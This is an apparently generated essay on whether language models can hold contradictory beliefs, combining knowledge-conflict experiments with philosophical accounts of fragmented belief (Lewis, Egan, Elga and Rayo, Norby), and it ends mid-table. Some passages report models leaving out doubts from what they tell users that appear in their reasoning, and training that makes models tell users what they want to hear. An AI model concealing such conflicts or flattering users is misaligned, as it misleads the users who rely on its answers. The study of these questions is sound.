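# Whether language models can hold two beliefs at once

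## What it means to hold two beliefs at once

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Most of the models that people talk to have had further training to make them act as assistants. Users and researchers describe these systems in the same terms they use for people. They say that a model thinks the bridge is in Prague, knows the boiling point of ethanol, or says one thing and believes another. Sometimes they say that a single model holds contradictory beliefs. It is unclear what this means even for a person, and applying it to a machine is harder still because the usual grounds for attributing beliefs were developed for people.

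A language model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris". If the prompt first says that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, the model may answer "New York". In a new conversation without the false sentence, it answers "Paris" again. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of this kind to illustrate an experiment on the network's internal workings.

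How often a model gives the false answer depends on the model and the falsehood. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made 62,992 pairings of countries with false capitals, and observed that the false sentence makes it ambiguous whether the task is to give the memorised capital or the supplied one. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), with Beijing and Paris as the competing answers, expects a well-trained model's accuracy to drop to moderate or low after one false sentence and almost to zero after a whole false paragraph. Newer models handle absurd claims better. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right on their own. The models resisted blatant falsehoods best, but mostly adopted plausible ones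 about psychology, economics or health. Only about a third of all responses flagged any conflict.

An observer who sees both answers has several descriptions to choose from:

- The model changed its mind. It believed Paris, read what the encyclopedia reports, and now believes New York.
- It holds both beliefs in separate compartments, and the wording of the prompt determines which one it uses.
- It is lying. It believes Paris throughout and says otherwise.
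- It is playing along. It believes Paris, but treats the question as being about the encyclopedia, or about a game in which the false sentence counts as true.
- It does not care. "New York" is text that fits, and so was "Paris".
- It has no beliefs, and so nothing to change, divide or hide.

The two answers alone are consistent with all six possibilities. To see what other evidence could help us choose among them, we need to know roughly how a language model gets from a question to an answer.

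### How a language model produces an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) briefly describes how a language model processes text. The model receives text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its context is all the text available to it, which includes the user's question, any pasted document, and whatever the model has already written in reply. The lists of numbers then pass through many layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms each list further. In "The capital of France is", for example, the list for "is" comes to include information about France and about capitals. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and they differ from one context to another.

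The network's final output is a probability for each possible next token. "Paris" should get a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. The software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the context, and runs the network again to get the next one. Many current models generate reasoning this way before the final answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer.

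How the network processes a given context depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developers feed the model the opening of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and shift the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. Repeating this over a great deal of text makes the model fluent and able to answer many questions correctly. Later training turns the predictor into an assistant. In the most common method, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and the developers adjust the weights towards the higher-rated answers. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods also make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

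An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The sentence about New York changes the context and therefore the activations, but whatever in the weights produced "Paris" stays the same. A new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the last one, unless software has copied notes from it into the context. It is therefore odd to say that the model as a whole "changed its mind", though perhaps not odd to say so of the model within one conversation.

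### Propositions, possible worlds and credences

Whether two beliefs conflict depends on their content. "Paris is the capital of France" and "La capitale de la France est Paris" are different sentences with the same content, which is called a proposition. Philosophers and logicians often model propositions with possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. In some possible worlds, the French government moved to Lyon in the nineteenth century and stayed there; in others, there is no France. In this model, the proposition that Paris is the capital of France is the set of all possible worlds in which this is true. Using the model doesn't require believing that the other worlds are real places.

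Two propositions conflict when their sets of possible worlds don't overlap. Assuming France can have only one capital (some countries, such as South Africa, have more), there is no possible world where both Paris and New York are its capital. Both claims could still be false, as they are in worlds where the capital is Lyon. But anyone who believes one is committed to rejecting the other, which is enough for a contradiction here. The formal model of belief uses the same worlds and describes a person's beliefs in terms of the worlds they have ruled out.

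Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that a proposition is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. The probability a model gives to the word "Paris" is an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in a text, so it can't be read directly as the model's credence that Paris is the capital of France. After the words "The boy got the capital of France wrong: he wrote", a good predictor should put most of its probability on other cities, however well it represents the geography.

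### What "two beliefs at once" can mean

Holding two beliefs at once may mean only having two compatible beliefs. There is nothing puzzling about believing both that Paris is the capital of France and that it lies on the Seine. Less obviously, "Paris is the capital of France" and "the encyclopedia gives New York as the capital" are also compatible, because encyclopedias can be wrong.

A model can also hold a belief of its own and represent somebody else's different belief without contradiction, though models sometimes confuse the two. *Mechanist* (2026) uses the example of the 2026 World Cup final, which took place in New Jersey. A model that gives the right location when asked only that question may say Los Angeles if the prompt mentions that James believes the final is there. Asked what James believes, the model may answer New Jersey. *Mechanist* reports such failures in GPT, Gemini, Claude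 and three other model families. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) includes a test item about a potter named Fatima, whose kiln has switched itself on overnight without her noticing. The correct answer is that she believes the kiln is off and cool, but the model answered that she believes it is hot. The correct answers are consistent in both stories, because a person can have a false belief about something while the model has a true one.

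Wrong answers to such questions also do not prove that a model has mixed up the two things. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, trace a related failure to confusion about the task. They report that when a prompt calls for acknowledging a user's false belief, models tend to check the claim against the facts instead, and that a single instruction can reverse this.

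Divided credence is also different from holding two beliefs. Someone who gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and New York 0.4 has a single state of uncertainty about the two. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a single degree of confidence that shows up noisily in many answers, and they note that people answer inconsistently too. Inconsistent answers can therefore come from one intermediate credence. If a model were only uncertain, we would expect it to hedge or to answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Uncertainty alone does not explain why a model would always answer "Paris" to the plain question and always answer "New York" after the encyclopedia sentence, unless that sentence shifted its credence.

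A model might instead replace one belief with another, so that it never holds both at once. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had models answer a factual question, then told them that a new source disagreed and asked again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the new source's answer about 85% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 about 53%. This looks like a change of mind. In a further test on 100 questions, he kept a false sentence in view and varied only the instruction. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

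The low figures show that the false sentence had not erased the learned answer, at least in three of the models, but they don't show that a model believed both. The instruction to use one's own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors, which would also give a person reason to keep her earlier belief. The questions were mostly about films and books, and without a document the models got only 40 to 62% of the larger question set right, so many of the answers they gave up were never settled knowledge.

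In the remaining case, a single believer holds two contradictory beliefs over the same period, but in different compartments. One belief guides its answers in some circumstances and the other in others, and because the two are never active together, the believer never has to choose between them. The capital of France example fits this case poorly in one respect, because the false claim comes from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) draws on a taxonomy that separates conflicts between context and training, as in the France example, from conflicts within what the model learned, which show up as different answers to differently worded questions. The second kind looks most like two standing beliefs.

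There is some evidence that training can produce the required separation. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows that a model may learn the same fact separately for each form in which it appears, such as once in English and once in Swahili. In small models, the paper finds that early multilingual learning is almost entirely divided in this way. Separate copies of a fact are merely redundant when they agree, but one can be wrong while the other is right. A model could then name different capitals for the same country in the two languages, even if neither prompt contained anything false.

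The dispute is over these compartments. Nobody doubts that a believer can hold compatible beliefs, be unsure, revise an opinion or keep track of someone else's. But each of these can look like a pair of contradictory beliefs if we look only at the answers, so anyone who claims to have found such a pair has to rule out all four.

### Why lying needs a different pair

A liar, roughly speaking, says what he believes to be false. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France but says that New York is. Self-contradiction requires two conflicting beliefs, and a person can hold both without saying anything. Holding both beliefs can also count against the charge of lying. If a model has a compartment in which New York is the capital and answers from it, the answer is wrong but sincere. To show that the model lied, one has to show that its belief about Paris was the active one when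 it said "New York".

Someone who plays along says something they don't believe, as a liar does, but without asserting it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate the difference with a sentence made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This is absurd as an assertion, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it. It isn't absurd if Robin reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether sentences of this form made sense. Acceptance rose by 40 points on average when Robin was reading aloud, and by 53 points when the models reasoned first. So models largely recognize the difference when they judge another speaker, but these results don't show whether a model is asserting or playing along when it answers "New York"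 itself.

The wordings that sway a model may hint at whether it believes a false claim or is only playing along. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models false claims such as "the capital of France is London", each worded in 19 ways. They used only facts that the model had right beforehand, and counted it as following the claim only if it then both denied that Paris was the capital and affirmed that London was. Appeals to authority and commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") were among the more persuasive wordings, while "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the less persuasive. But "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high. A person who goes along with a supposition has not acquired a belief, so playing along seems the better description, at least for that wording. Larger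 models tended to follow the false claim less, as did most models with assistant training. The latter result is slightly at odds with the idea that such training simply teaches models to please.

Some of the results from Luo and colleagues look more like concealment. Gemini and two other models mentioned the conflict between the document and their own knowledge noticeably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Even so, leaving out a doubt falls short of asserting something one believes to be false.

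### The question of justification

All of this assumes that models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the simplest argument that they do. Models reliably name the capital of France correctly, so it is natural to say that they know it, and since knowledge is a kind of belief, they have beliefs. The argument depends on the first step, which a sceptic would not accept. The network might predict text without representing the world at all, or it might represent the world in states that are not beliefs, since a false belief is defective and not every representation is held to that standard. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to the sceptic who says that a model merely predicts sequences. They argue that what a system was trained to do does not determine how it does it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and yet humans track the truth about some things.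 They accept that this shows only that a model trained to predict text could still have beliefs.

A bet can show which of two things a person thinks is more likely. If she would rather have a dollar if Paris is the capital than a dollar if New York is, she thinks Paris is more likely. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want it. However, researchers can read and change every one of a model's activations, which nobody can do with a human brain. The question is what combination of answers, choices and internal measurements would justify saying that a model holds two contradictory beliefs, rather than that it changed its mind, is pretending or has no belief at all.

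Whether a language model can hold two beliefs at once depends partly on what counts as the believer. The candidates Smolin and Wilder list are the trained model, the model running on one particular context, and a persona that the model takes on. If each conversation counts as a separate believer, then answering "Paris" in one and "New York" in another is like two people disagreeing, and neither believer has contradicted itself.

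## Belief as a set of possible worlds, and how contradiction divides it

The standard formal model of belief assumes a single believer and represents all her beliefs with one set of possible worlds, B, which contains the worlds she has not ruled out. She believes a proposition p when p is true in every world in B. The model treats a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true, so she believes p when B is a subset of p (B ⊆ p).

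Suppose Ana is sure that Paris is the capital of France but has no idea whether it rained there yesterday. Paris is the capital in every world in her B. In some of those worlds it rained and in others it stayed dry, so she believes neither that it rained nor that it didn't. If she reads and trusts a report that it rained, the dry worlds drop out of B, which shrinks as she comes to believe more.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, calls models of this kind unified because they use the same set of worlds to explain everything a person does because of her beliefs. He adopts Frank Ramsey's picture of belief as a map by which we steer, and in a unified model a person has only one map.

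### What follows from having a single set

If B lies inside both p and q, then B ⊆ p ∩ q, so anyone who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction, "p and q". A proposition p entails q when every p-world is a q-world, or p ⊆ q. If B lies inside p, it then lies inside q as well, so anyone who believes p also believes q. Together these results mean that a believer accepts everything that follows from all her beliefs combined, however long the proof. She also believes every truth of mathematics, because those truths hold in all possible worlds, including every world in B.

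Nobody is like this. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, points out that such a believer would not need a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as she saw it. He also repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William believed that he could avoid war with France. Every world without a war is a world without a nuclear war, so on this model he also believed that he could avoid a nuclear war with France, although he had no concept of nuclear war.

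The problem is much worse if Ana believes both p and not-p. Not-p is the set of all worlds outside p, so her B has to lie wholly inside p and wholly outside it, and only the empty set does that. The empty set lies inside every set, so by the definition Ana believes every proposition, including that Paris is the capital of France, that New York is, and that France does not exist. Logicians call a version of this result explosion. Johnston (2022) explains in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* that anything follows from inconsistent premises in classical logic, so someone who reasons classically can do little with inconsistent beliefs. An empty B also can't help us predict what Ana will do, because it contains no world for her to act in.

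The unified model therefore cannot describe a person who contradicts herself on one subject and is sensible about the rest, yet such people seem to be common. Johnston retells a story of the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who asked a friend at a conference to lend her money because she had forgotten her wallet, and then looked for her wallet to put the money in. Her contradictory beliefs about the wallet did not make her believe unrelated falsehoods, such as that the moon was made of cheese.

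Replacing the set with credences weakens some of these results. A function C gives each world a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1. The credence in p is the total for all the p-worlds. If p entails q, then C(q) is at least as high as C(p), so the result about entailment still holds. The result about conjunction weakens, because C(p and q) can be as low as C(p) + C(q) − 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of two propositions may have a credence of only 0.8 in their conjunction. If we count a credence as a belief only above 0.85, she believes each proposition but not their conjunction. However, C(p) and C(not-p) always add up to 1, so nobody with a single credence function can be confident of both p and not-p.

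### Nassau Street and the railway

The best-known example of a divided belief state is one David Lewis gave from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the tracks would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the third would be false.

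Four worlds are enough to model the example, if we allow each line only two directions:

| World | Tracks | Nassau Street | Tracks run north-south? | Street runs east-west? | Parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | north-south | north-south | yes | no | yes |
| w2 | north-south | east-west | yes | yes | no |
| w3 | east-west | north-south | no | no | no |
| w4 | east-west | east-west | no | yes | yes |

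"The tracks run north-south" is the set {w1, w2}, "the street runs east-west" is {w2, w4}, and "they are parallel" is {w1, w4}. Each pair of sets overlaps, since the first and second share w2, the first and third share w1, and the second and third share w4. But no world is in all three. A single B inside all three would therefore be empty, and Lewis would have believed everything.

He plainly didn't, and his explanation was that his beliefs were in fragments. Different fragments came into action in different situations, but never all at once. Egan describes behaviour that would support this account. Walking along Nassau Street, Lewis points across the street when someone asks him which way is north. On the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

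He could instead have two belief states, or fragments: {w1} when he is on the train and {w4} when he is on the street. Lewis's rule is that a person believes something if it is true according to at least one of his fragments. {w1} lies inside "the tracks run north-south", {w4} lies inside "the street runs east-west", and both lie inside "they are parallel", so he believes each of the three. He doesn't believe the conjunction of the first two, because it is true only in w2 and neither fragment lies inside {w2}. He therefore doesn't believe the conjunction of all three either. The closure results hold within each fragment and fail only for premises from different fragments. Lewis advises against reasoning from such mixtures.

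Lewis's fragments directly contradict each other, although no two of the three beliefs on the original list do. In w1 the street runs north-south, so on the train Lewis believes that it runs north-south, while on foot he believes that it runs east-west.

It also lets us tell Lewis apart from someone who is merely unsure. Suppose a walker has a single credence function that gives a third each to w1, w2 and w4. Each of the three propositions is true in two of those worlds, so her credence in each is 2/3. No single function can do better for all three, since every world makes at most two of them true. If forced to choose, she will point along the tracks when she is on the train, point across the street when she is on foot, and say that the two are parallel, which are the same answers as in Egan's story. We can separate the two cases by offering bets that pay a dollar if a given proposition is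 true. She should pay no more than about 67 cents for a bet on any of the three, while a fully confident Lewis would pay nearly a dollar. We can also ask, on the train, which way Nassau Street runs. The uncertain walker will say east-west, and the Lewis with two fragments will say north-south.

Lewis also considered a stricter rule, on which something counts as believed only if it is true according to every fragment. In the Princeton case, this leaves only the belief that the street and tracks are parallel, and whatever follows from it. The result is the same as if he had one state, {w1, w4}, and didn't know which way the pair ran. The strict rule removes the contradiction by excluding the beliefs that produced it, and Lewis noted that it may exclude things explicitly in the collection. Anyone who wants to describe contradictory beliefs needs the looser rule or something like it.

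Once Lewis noticed the problem, he came to think both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast-southwest. Neither runs that way in any of the four worlds, so both of his fragments were wrong.

He applied the same account to things that are not believers, such as data banks, encyclopedias and works of fiction. He discussed a paper by Nuel Belnap on how a question-answering computer should limit the effects of inconsistencies in its data. So a collection of information can be fragmented even if no one believes any of it. If a language model's answers were divided in the same way, we would still need some other reason to call them beliefs.

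### Which fragment, and when

Stalnaker developed a similar account of divided belief states in the 1980s, and Donald Davidson arrived at one by thinking about irrationality. In an earlier paper, from 2008, Egan argued that such a division can be useful. If some of a person's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, she is better off keeping the beliefs they produce separate, so that they can't distort all her other beliefs or misdirect too many of her actions.

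His later paper replaces Ramsey's map with an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who compares a person's beliefs to an atlas that she steers by one page at a time. In the formal model, the atlas is a set of sets of worlds, and Lewis's is {{w1}, {w4}}. Egan points out that the model is still incomplete, because it also has to specify when each page is in use. A second man who steers by {w4} on the train and by {w1} on the street has the same atlas as Lewis but points in different directions from him.

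Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, do this with what they call an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information that the person can immediately use in that condition. For Lewis the table would begin like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible in that condition |
|---|---|
| On the train, someone asks which way is north | The tracks and the street both run north-south |
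| On Nassau Street, someone asks which way is north | The tracks and the street both run east-west |

One of Elga and Rayo's examples is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks thin, bearded men out of a line-up, but when she works with a police artist she just as confidently describes a fat man without a beard. She doesn't hesitate over either task, so it would be wrong to call her unsure. Saying that she believes the man was bearded and also believes that he wasn't is not enough, because the same is true of a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones. The table records the difference between the two witnesses.

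A time and place are often not enough to specify an elicitation condition. Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's about a chess player, Ron, who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both at the same moment in the same room. One belief state guides his moves and another guides what he says, so the table needs a row for each kind of behaviour.

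The credence version puts a credence function in each row. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a theory of decision on this basis. In ordinary decision theory, a rational person works out how good each possible outcome of an act would be, weights it by her credence in that outcome, and chooses the act with the highest total. In their version, she does this using the credences from the row for her situation. Her credences in p and not-p still add up to 1 within each row, but she can be 95% sure of p in one row and 95% sure of not-p in another.

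We can write a table of this kind for the capital of France, with Paris in the row for the plain question and New York in the row for the question that follows the encyclopedia sentence. But there are two reasons to be cautious about reading this as a pair of beliefs. First, Elga and Rayo's tables predict behaviour only for agents that use their information to further their goals, and a model that is playing along would give the same two answers. Second, Egan notes that a unified model of belief already allows for different states at different times, provided that a plausible series of updates leads from the earlier to the later. The two answers would show a division only if no plausible update, such as accepting the encyclopedia sentence, could connect them.

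### Information that is present but out of reach

Fragments need not contradict each other. Egan's main example is a woman called Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her to name the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If someone asks her whether the youngest child's name was Gretl, which requires the same information, she nods and says that of course it was.

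No single set of worlds fits both answers. If her B contains only Gretl-worlds, she should have been able to answer the open question. If it also contains worlds where the child has some other name, she should have been unsure about the direct question. A single credence function doesn't fit both answers either, because her direct answer implies a high credence in "Gretl" and her failure on the open question implies a low one. With two fragments, the state that guides her when she hears the name contains only Gretl-worlds, while the state that guides her when she has to produce it also contains many others.

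Lucille's two sets overlap, unlike Lewis's. Her open-question state lacks information that her other state includes, but some worlds are compatible with both. Lewis's sets, {w1} and {w4}, have no world in common, so they contradict each other. A language model that fails to name a city under one wording but names it correctly under another is like Lucille. A model is like Lewis only if it gives confident answers that can't both be true.

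Elga and Rayo's example of a man called Jack raises a problem for the reply that Lucille has no belief about the name until she hears it, and then quickly forms one. Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number. If he too forms the belief only when asked, Elga and Rayo ask what about him beforehand made the answer come so easily. If nothing did, then his memories are not part of his state of mind. If he had a memory that only certain questions could turn into a belief, then the theory must list those questions, and that list is an access table.

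Lewis's rule implies that information in one row of the table is enough for belief, and Stalnaker relied on the same rule in his book *Inquiry* (1984). Elga and Rayo find the rule tempting but reject it. They think we should credit someone with a belief when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily regard as typical of that belief. Under Lewis's rule, a person has contradictory beliefs as soon as any two rows conflict, however rare the circumstances. Under Elga and Rayo's, her table must predict enough of the behaviour typical of each belief. Someone like the witness, whose behaviour is evenly divided, may not show enough for either, and she would then have no settled belief about the beard rather than two contradictory ones.

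A divided belief state also has to stay divided as new evidence comes in. Egan observes that if every new fact updated every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to see how anyone became divided. He describes a friend whose power went out during a film. The friend decided to check his email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer, though he knew that computers need electricity. One way to describe his mistake is that he added the power cut to the state that guided his use of the television but not to the one that guided his use of the computer.

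### Dividing the worlds by questions

Dividing belief into fragments doesn't solve the problem of King William. His belief about nuclear war would follow from the single belief that he can avoid war with France, so every fragment containing that belief also contains the one about nuclear war. Lewis accepted this. His account blocks inferences that combine premises from different fragments, but not inferences from a single premise.

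Hoek shows that if beliefs are modeled as sets of possible worlds, even the weak assumption that a person who believes a conjunction believes each of its parts implies that people believe every consequence of each of their beliefs. The assumption seems safe, since anyone who believes "tigers and zebras are striped" seems to believe that tigers are striped. But if p entails q, then p and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the model treats them as the same proposition. Anyone who believes p therefore believes "p and q", and so believes q.

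Yalcin and Hoek respond by treating beliefs as answers to questions. A question divides the worlds into groups, called the question partition, with one group for each complete answer. "Which way do the tracks run?" divides the four Princeton worlds into {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Someone who thinks only in terms of this question can believe that the tracks run north-south, because that is one of the groups. But she can't believe that the street and the tracks are parallel, because that proposition, {w1, w4}, contains one world from each group, and her question doesn't separate the worlds within a group.

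The same idea explains the case of King William. His question divided the worlds into those with a war against France and those without. "There will be no nuclear war" is true throughout the second group and in the part of the first where the war is fought with muskets. He made no distinction between kinds of war that would split the first group, so he could not have held this belief. In a similar example from Hoek, Emma thinks that the car keys are nowhere in the house, but she has never considered the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door. We may not want to say that she has a belief about that drawer.

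Coarse questions explain why someone lacks a belief, but they can't by themselves explain why someone has two beliefs that conflict. Suppose that Ana has a single nonempty set of worlds, B, and that we describe her beliefs using several questions. Her answer to each question consists of all the groups that contain at least one world in B, so every answer includes the whole of B. Any two of her answers therefore share at least the worlds in B and can't contradict each other, however coarse the questions are. For a contradiction, she needs a separate belief state for each question, with nothing forcing those states to agree. In a talk on whether delusions are beliefs, Möller Kalpak describes Yalcin's own account as treating beliefs as both relative to questions and divided into compartments, which may be inconsistent with each other.

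Hoek prefers a web of questions to isolated compartments. In his account, a person's views are connected through the subjects they share, but she can still be inconsistent where she hasn't made a connection. His example is Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but has never put the two together. When someone asks whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he checks his diary, finds nothing there, and comes to believe that he is. Kipper and colleagues (2024) object in *Idle Questions* that the web, much like the models it was meant to replace, implies that people believe too many of the consequences of their beliefs, and that it ties belief too rigidly to action.

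The partitions that questions produce are also too coarse for some cases that matter with language models. "What is the capital of France?" has the same possible answers in English and in Swahili, so it produces the same partition in both. Putting a false sentence about an encyclopedia before the question doesn't change the partition either. If a model gives different answers in these cases, the partition can't explain the difference, so the elicitation conditions have to include the language or the rest of the prompt.

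### Impossible worlds, stored sentences and weaker logics

All these proposals keep the possible worlds and change how they are grouped. We could instead keep a single belief state and allow it to contain impossible worlds, in which some contradictions are true. We could add to the Princeton example a world w5 where the tracks run north-south, the street runs east-west and the two are parallel. If Lewis's belief state is {w5}, he has all three beliefs. As long as w5 doesn't make everything else true, he doesn't have to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

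Lewis and Stalnaker both rejected impossible worlds, but Egan's objection doesn't depend on that. Someone guided by w5 would always act as if he thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. It is hard to say what that would involve, but he might choose his directions at random or read up on exotic geometries before going out. Lewis instead followed one consistent map on the train and another on the street, and a single inconsistent state doesn't predict either pattern. Allowing inconsistency therefore doesn't solve the unified model's problem, which is that it has only one state.

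Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) adds a doubt about what the impossible worlds would be like. He imagines making a chess move without seeing that it allows an easy checkmate, and asks what impossible situation he is supposed to have had in mind. It might be one where his opponent's bishop can't move, or one where the threat isn't a threat, but no answer seems right. He had all the information he needed but lacked access to it. He finds fragments more promising, though still a crude simplification.

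Another approach treats belief as a collection of stored sentences, sometimes called a belief box, instead of a set of possible worlds. The box can hold "the tracks run north-south", "the street runs east-west" and "they are parallel" without holding their conjunction. It can even hold a sentence and its negation, because the consequences of stored sentences aren't added to the box until the believer infers them. An advantage of this approach is that it explains missing consequences and contradictions in the same way.

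It is hard to say which further beliefs a person has by virtue of the sentences in the box. Someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm surely also believes that it is evening. Hoek points out that no general rule about the form of sentences links these two beliefs, and that if we list the permitted inferences one by one, the choice of where to stop is arbitrary. He thinks impossible worlds have the same problem, since their defenders usually construct them from collections of sentences. A box also doesn't explain why Lewis used one sentence on the train and a different one on the street. Explaining that requires something like an access table, or an account of how the mind finds and processes what it has stored. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats the second kind of account as an alternative to fragments.

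We could also keep the beliefs together and weaken the logic. In some logics, a contradiction does not entail everything, because the premises of a valid argument have to be relevant to its conclusion. Lewis replied that irrelevance was not the problem, because inferring a conjunction from its three conjuncts is as relevant as an inference can be, yet it led from three things he believed to something he never believed.

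Unlike stored sentences, fragments, at least as Elga and Rayo understand them, don't commit us to a claim about what is inside the believer. Elga and Rayo compare a fast answer to a book that arrives promptly, whose buyer doesn't care whether the shop had it in stock or printed it that morning. They also want to be able to say, for example, that two aliens have the same information even if nothing in their heads is alike. Making no claim about internals makes access tables easy to apply to a language model, whose internal workings differ from ours and are only partly understood. It also invites Norby's complaint, in *Against fragmentation*, that talk of fragments picks out nothing psychological.

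## When a division explains a model's answers and when it only redescribes them

Norby develops his complaint through a variant of Lewis's example. A man called Magellan has three beliefs about two streets, and the beliefs can't all be true. He relies on the first two when he gives some directions and on the third when he gives others. Defenders of fragments say he keeps the third belief in a separate fragment. Norby thinks this only repeats, in figurative terms, that Magellan acts on a belief in some circumstances and not in others.

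The complaint applies equally to language models. Their answers often vary with the prompt. If this alone made a model fragmented, calling it fragmented would mean only that its answers vary.

### Norby's argument

Norby concludes that fragments are unlikely to match any division that psychology recognises, such as separate memory systems. People seem to have one system for knowledge about animals and another for knowledge about tools, but what they remember at a given moment also depends on cues, which select memories within a system. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, although the same system may store both. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. If she never notices the conflict because different cues bring back different beliefs, her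 fragments divide a single memory system.

A defender could reply that fragments are only a useful way to model a person, whatever is going on inside her. The theory's law would then be that someone who believes p behaves as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But Norby can find no account of what "active" means except that the fragment is guiding behaviour, so the law amounts to saying that someone disposed to behave as if p is true is disposed to behave as if p is true. We could get real predictions by replacing "active" with the actual conditions, such as which cues bring back which memories, but Norby thinks that those conditions alone would then produce the predictions and we could drop the fragments.

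Under a weaker law, someone who believes p behaves in some circumstances as if p is true. People who don't believe p also do this. In an example Norby adapts from Stalnaker, someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. On the traditional view, belief differs from this kind of acceptance because it guides a person across a wide range of circumstances. A fragment that is active in only a few circumstances may be indistinguishable from acceptance. The same problem arises with a model that names New York only after reading the encyclopedia sentence.

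### Replies to the argument

Johnston isn't sure the argument is fatal, because a defender could still work out when each fragment becomes active, perhaps with help from research on memory. She objects instead that people sometimes use conflicting beliefs in a single piece of reasoning, and that they are right to. One of her examples is a smoker who resolves for the fourth time to quit. The smoker's record is evidence that she will fail again, but she is also the person who decides whether to smoke, which gives her a different kind of reason to believe she will succeed. Johnston argues that the smoker would reason badly if she could use only one of these beliefs at a time. If that is right, a theory of fragments has to explain what happens when two of them are in use together.

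Egan shares the worry about triviality. He observes that if we can divide elicitation conditions as finely as we like, we can find a fragmented belief state to fit any behaviour. He thinks there should be something a person could do that would make it inappropriate to explain her behaviour by her beliefs. We could ensure this, he says, by requiring fragments to correspond to how the mind stores its representations, or by relying on general constraints on what makes sense as an interpretation of a believer.

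Norby's claim that we can drop the fragments once we know the conditions also has a gap. Suppose getting on a train changes Lewis's answers about the railway, Nassau Street, the position of the river and the direction of the sunset. We could list a condition for each answer, but the list would leave out the fact that the answers change together. Someone who knew this could ask him about the river and predict what he would say about the sunset. Grouping beliefs into fragments is informative when many answers depend on the same few changes.

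### Counting the possible patterns

Counting the possible patterns of answers shows how much this grouping matters (the example and arithmetic are the author's own). Suppose a researcher asks a model ten yes/no questions, each in the same twenty framings, such as a plain question, a quiz, a letter from a child and a translation into Swahili. The questions are logically independent, so every combination of answers is consistent. The researcher collects 200 answers, which could form any of 2²⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 61 digits.

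An account that gives the model one fragment per framing fits all these patterns, but it would have fit any answers the model gave. It also predicts nothing, because under this account nine answers in a framing don't constrain the tenth, and neither do the answers in other framings.

Now suppose there are only two fragments, and each settles all ten questions. Each fragment has 2¹⁰ possible sets of answers. Each of the twenty framings calls up one fragment or the other, which can happen in 2²⁰ ways. The account therefore allows at most 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about a trillion. (The true number is lower, because swapping the two fragments and their framings gives the same pattern.) These make up less than one in 2¹⁵⁹ of all the patterns, so random answers would almost never fit.

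The account becomes stricter if the researcher decides which framings go with which fragment before she sees any answers:

| Number of fragments | Most patterns allowed, framings sorted afterwards | Most patterns allowed, framings sorted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
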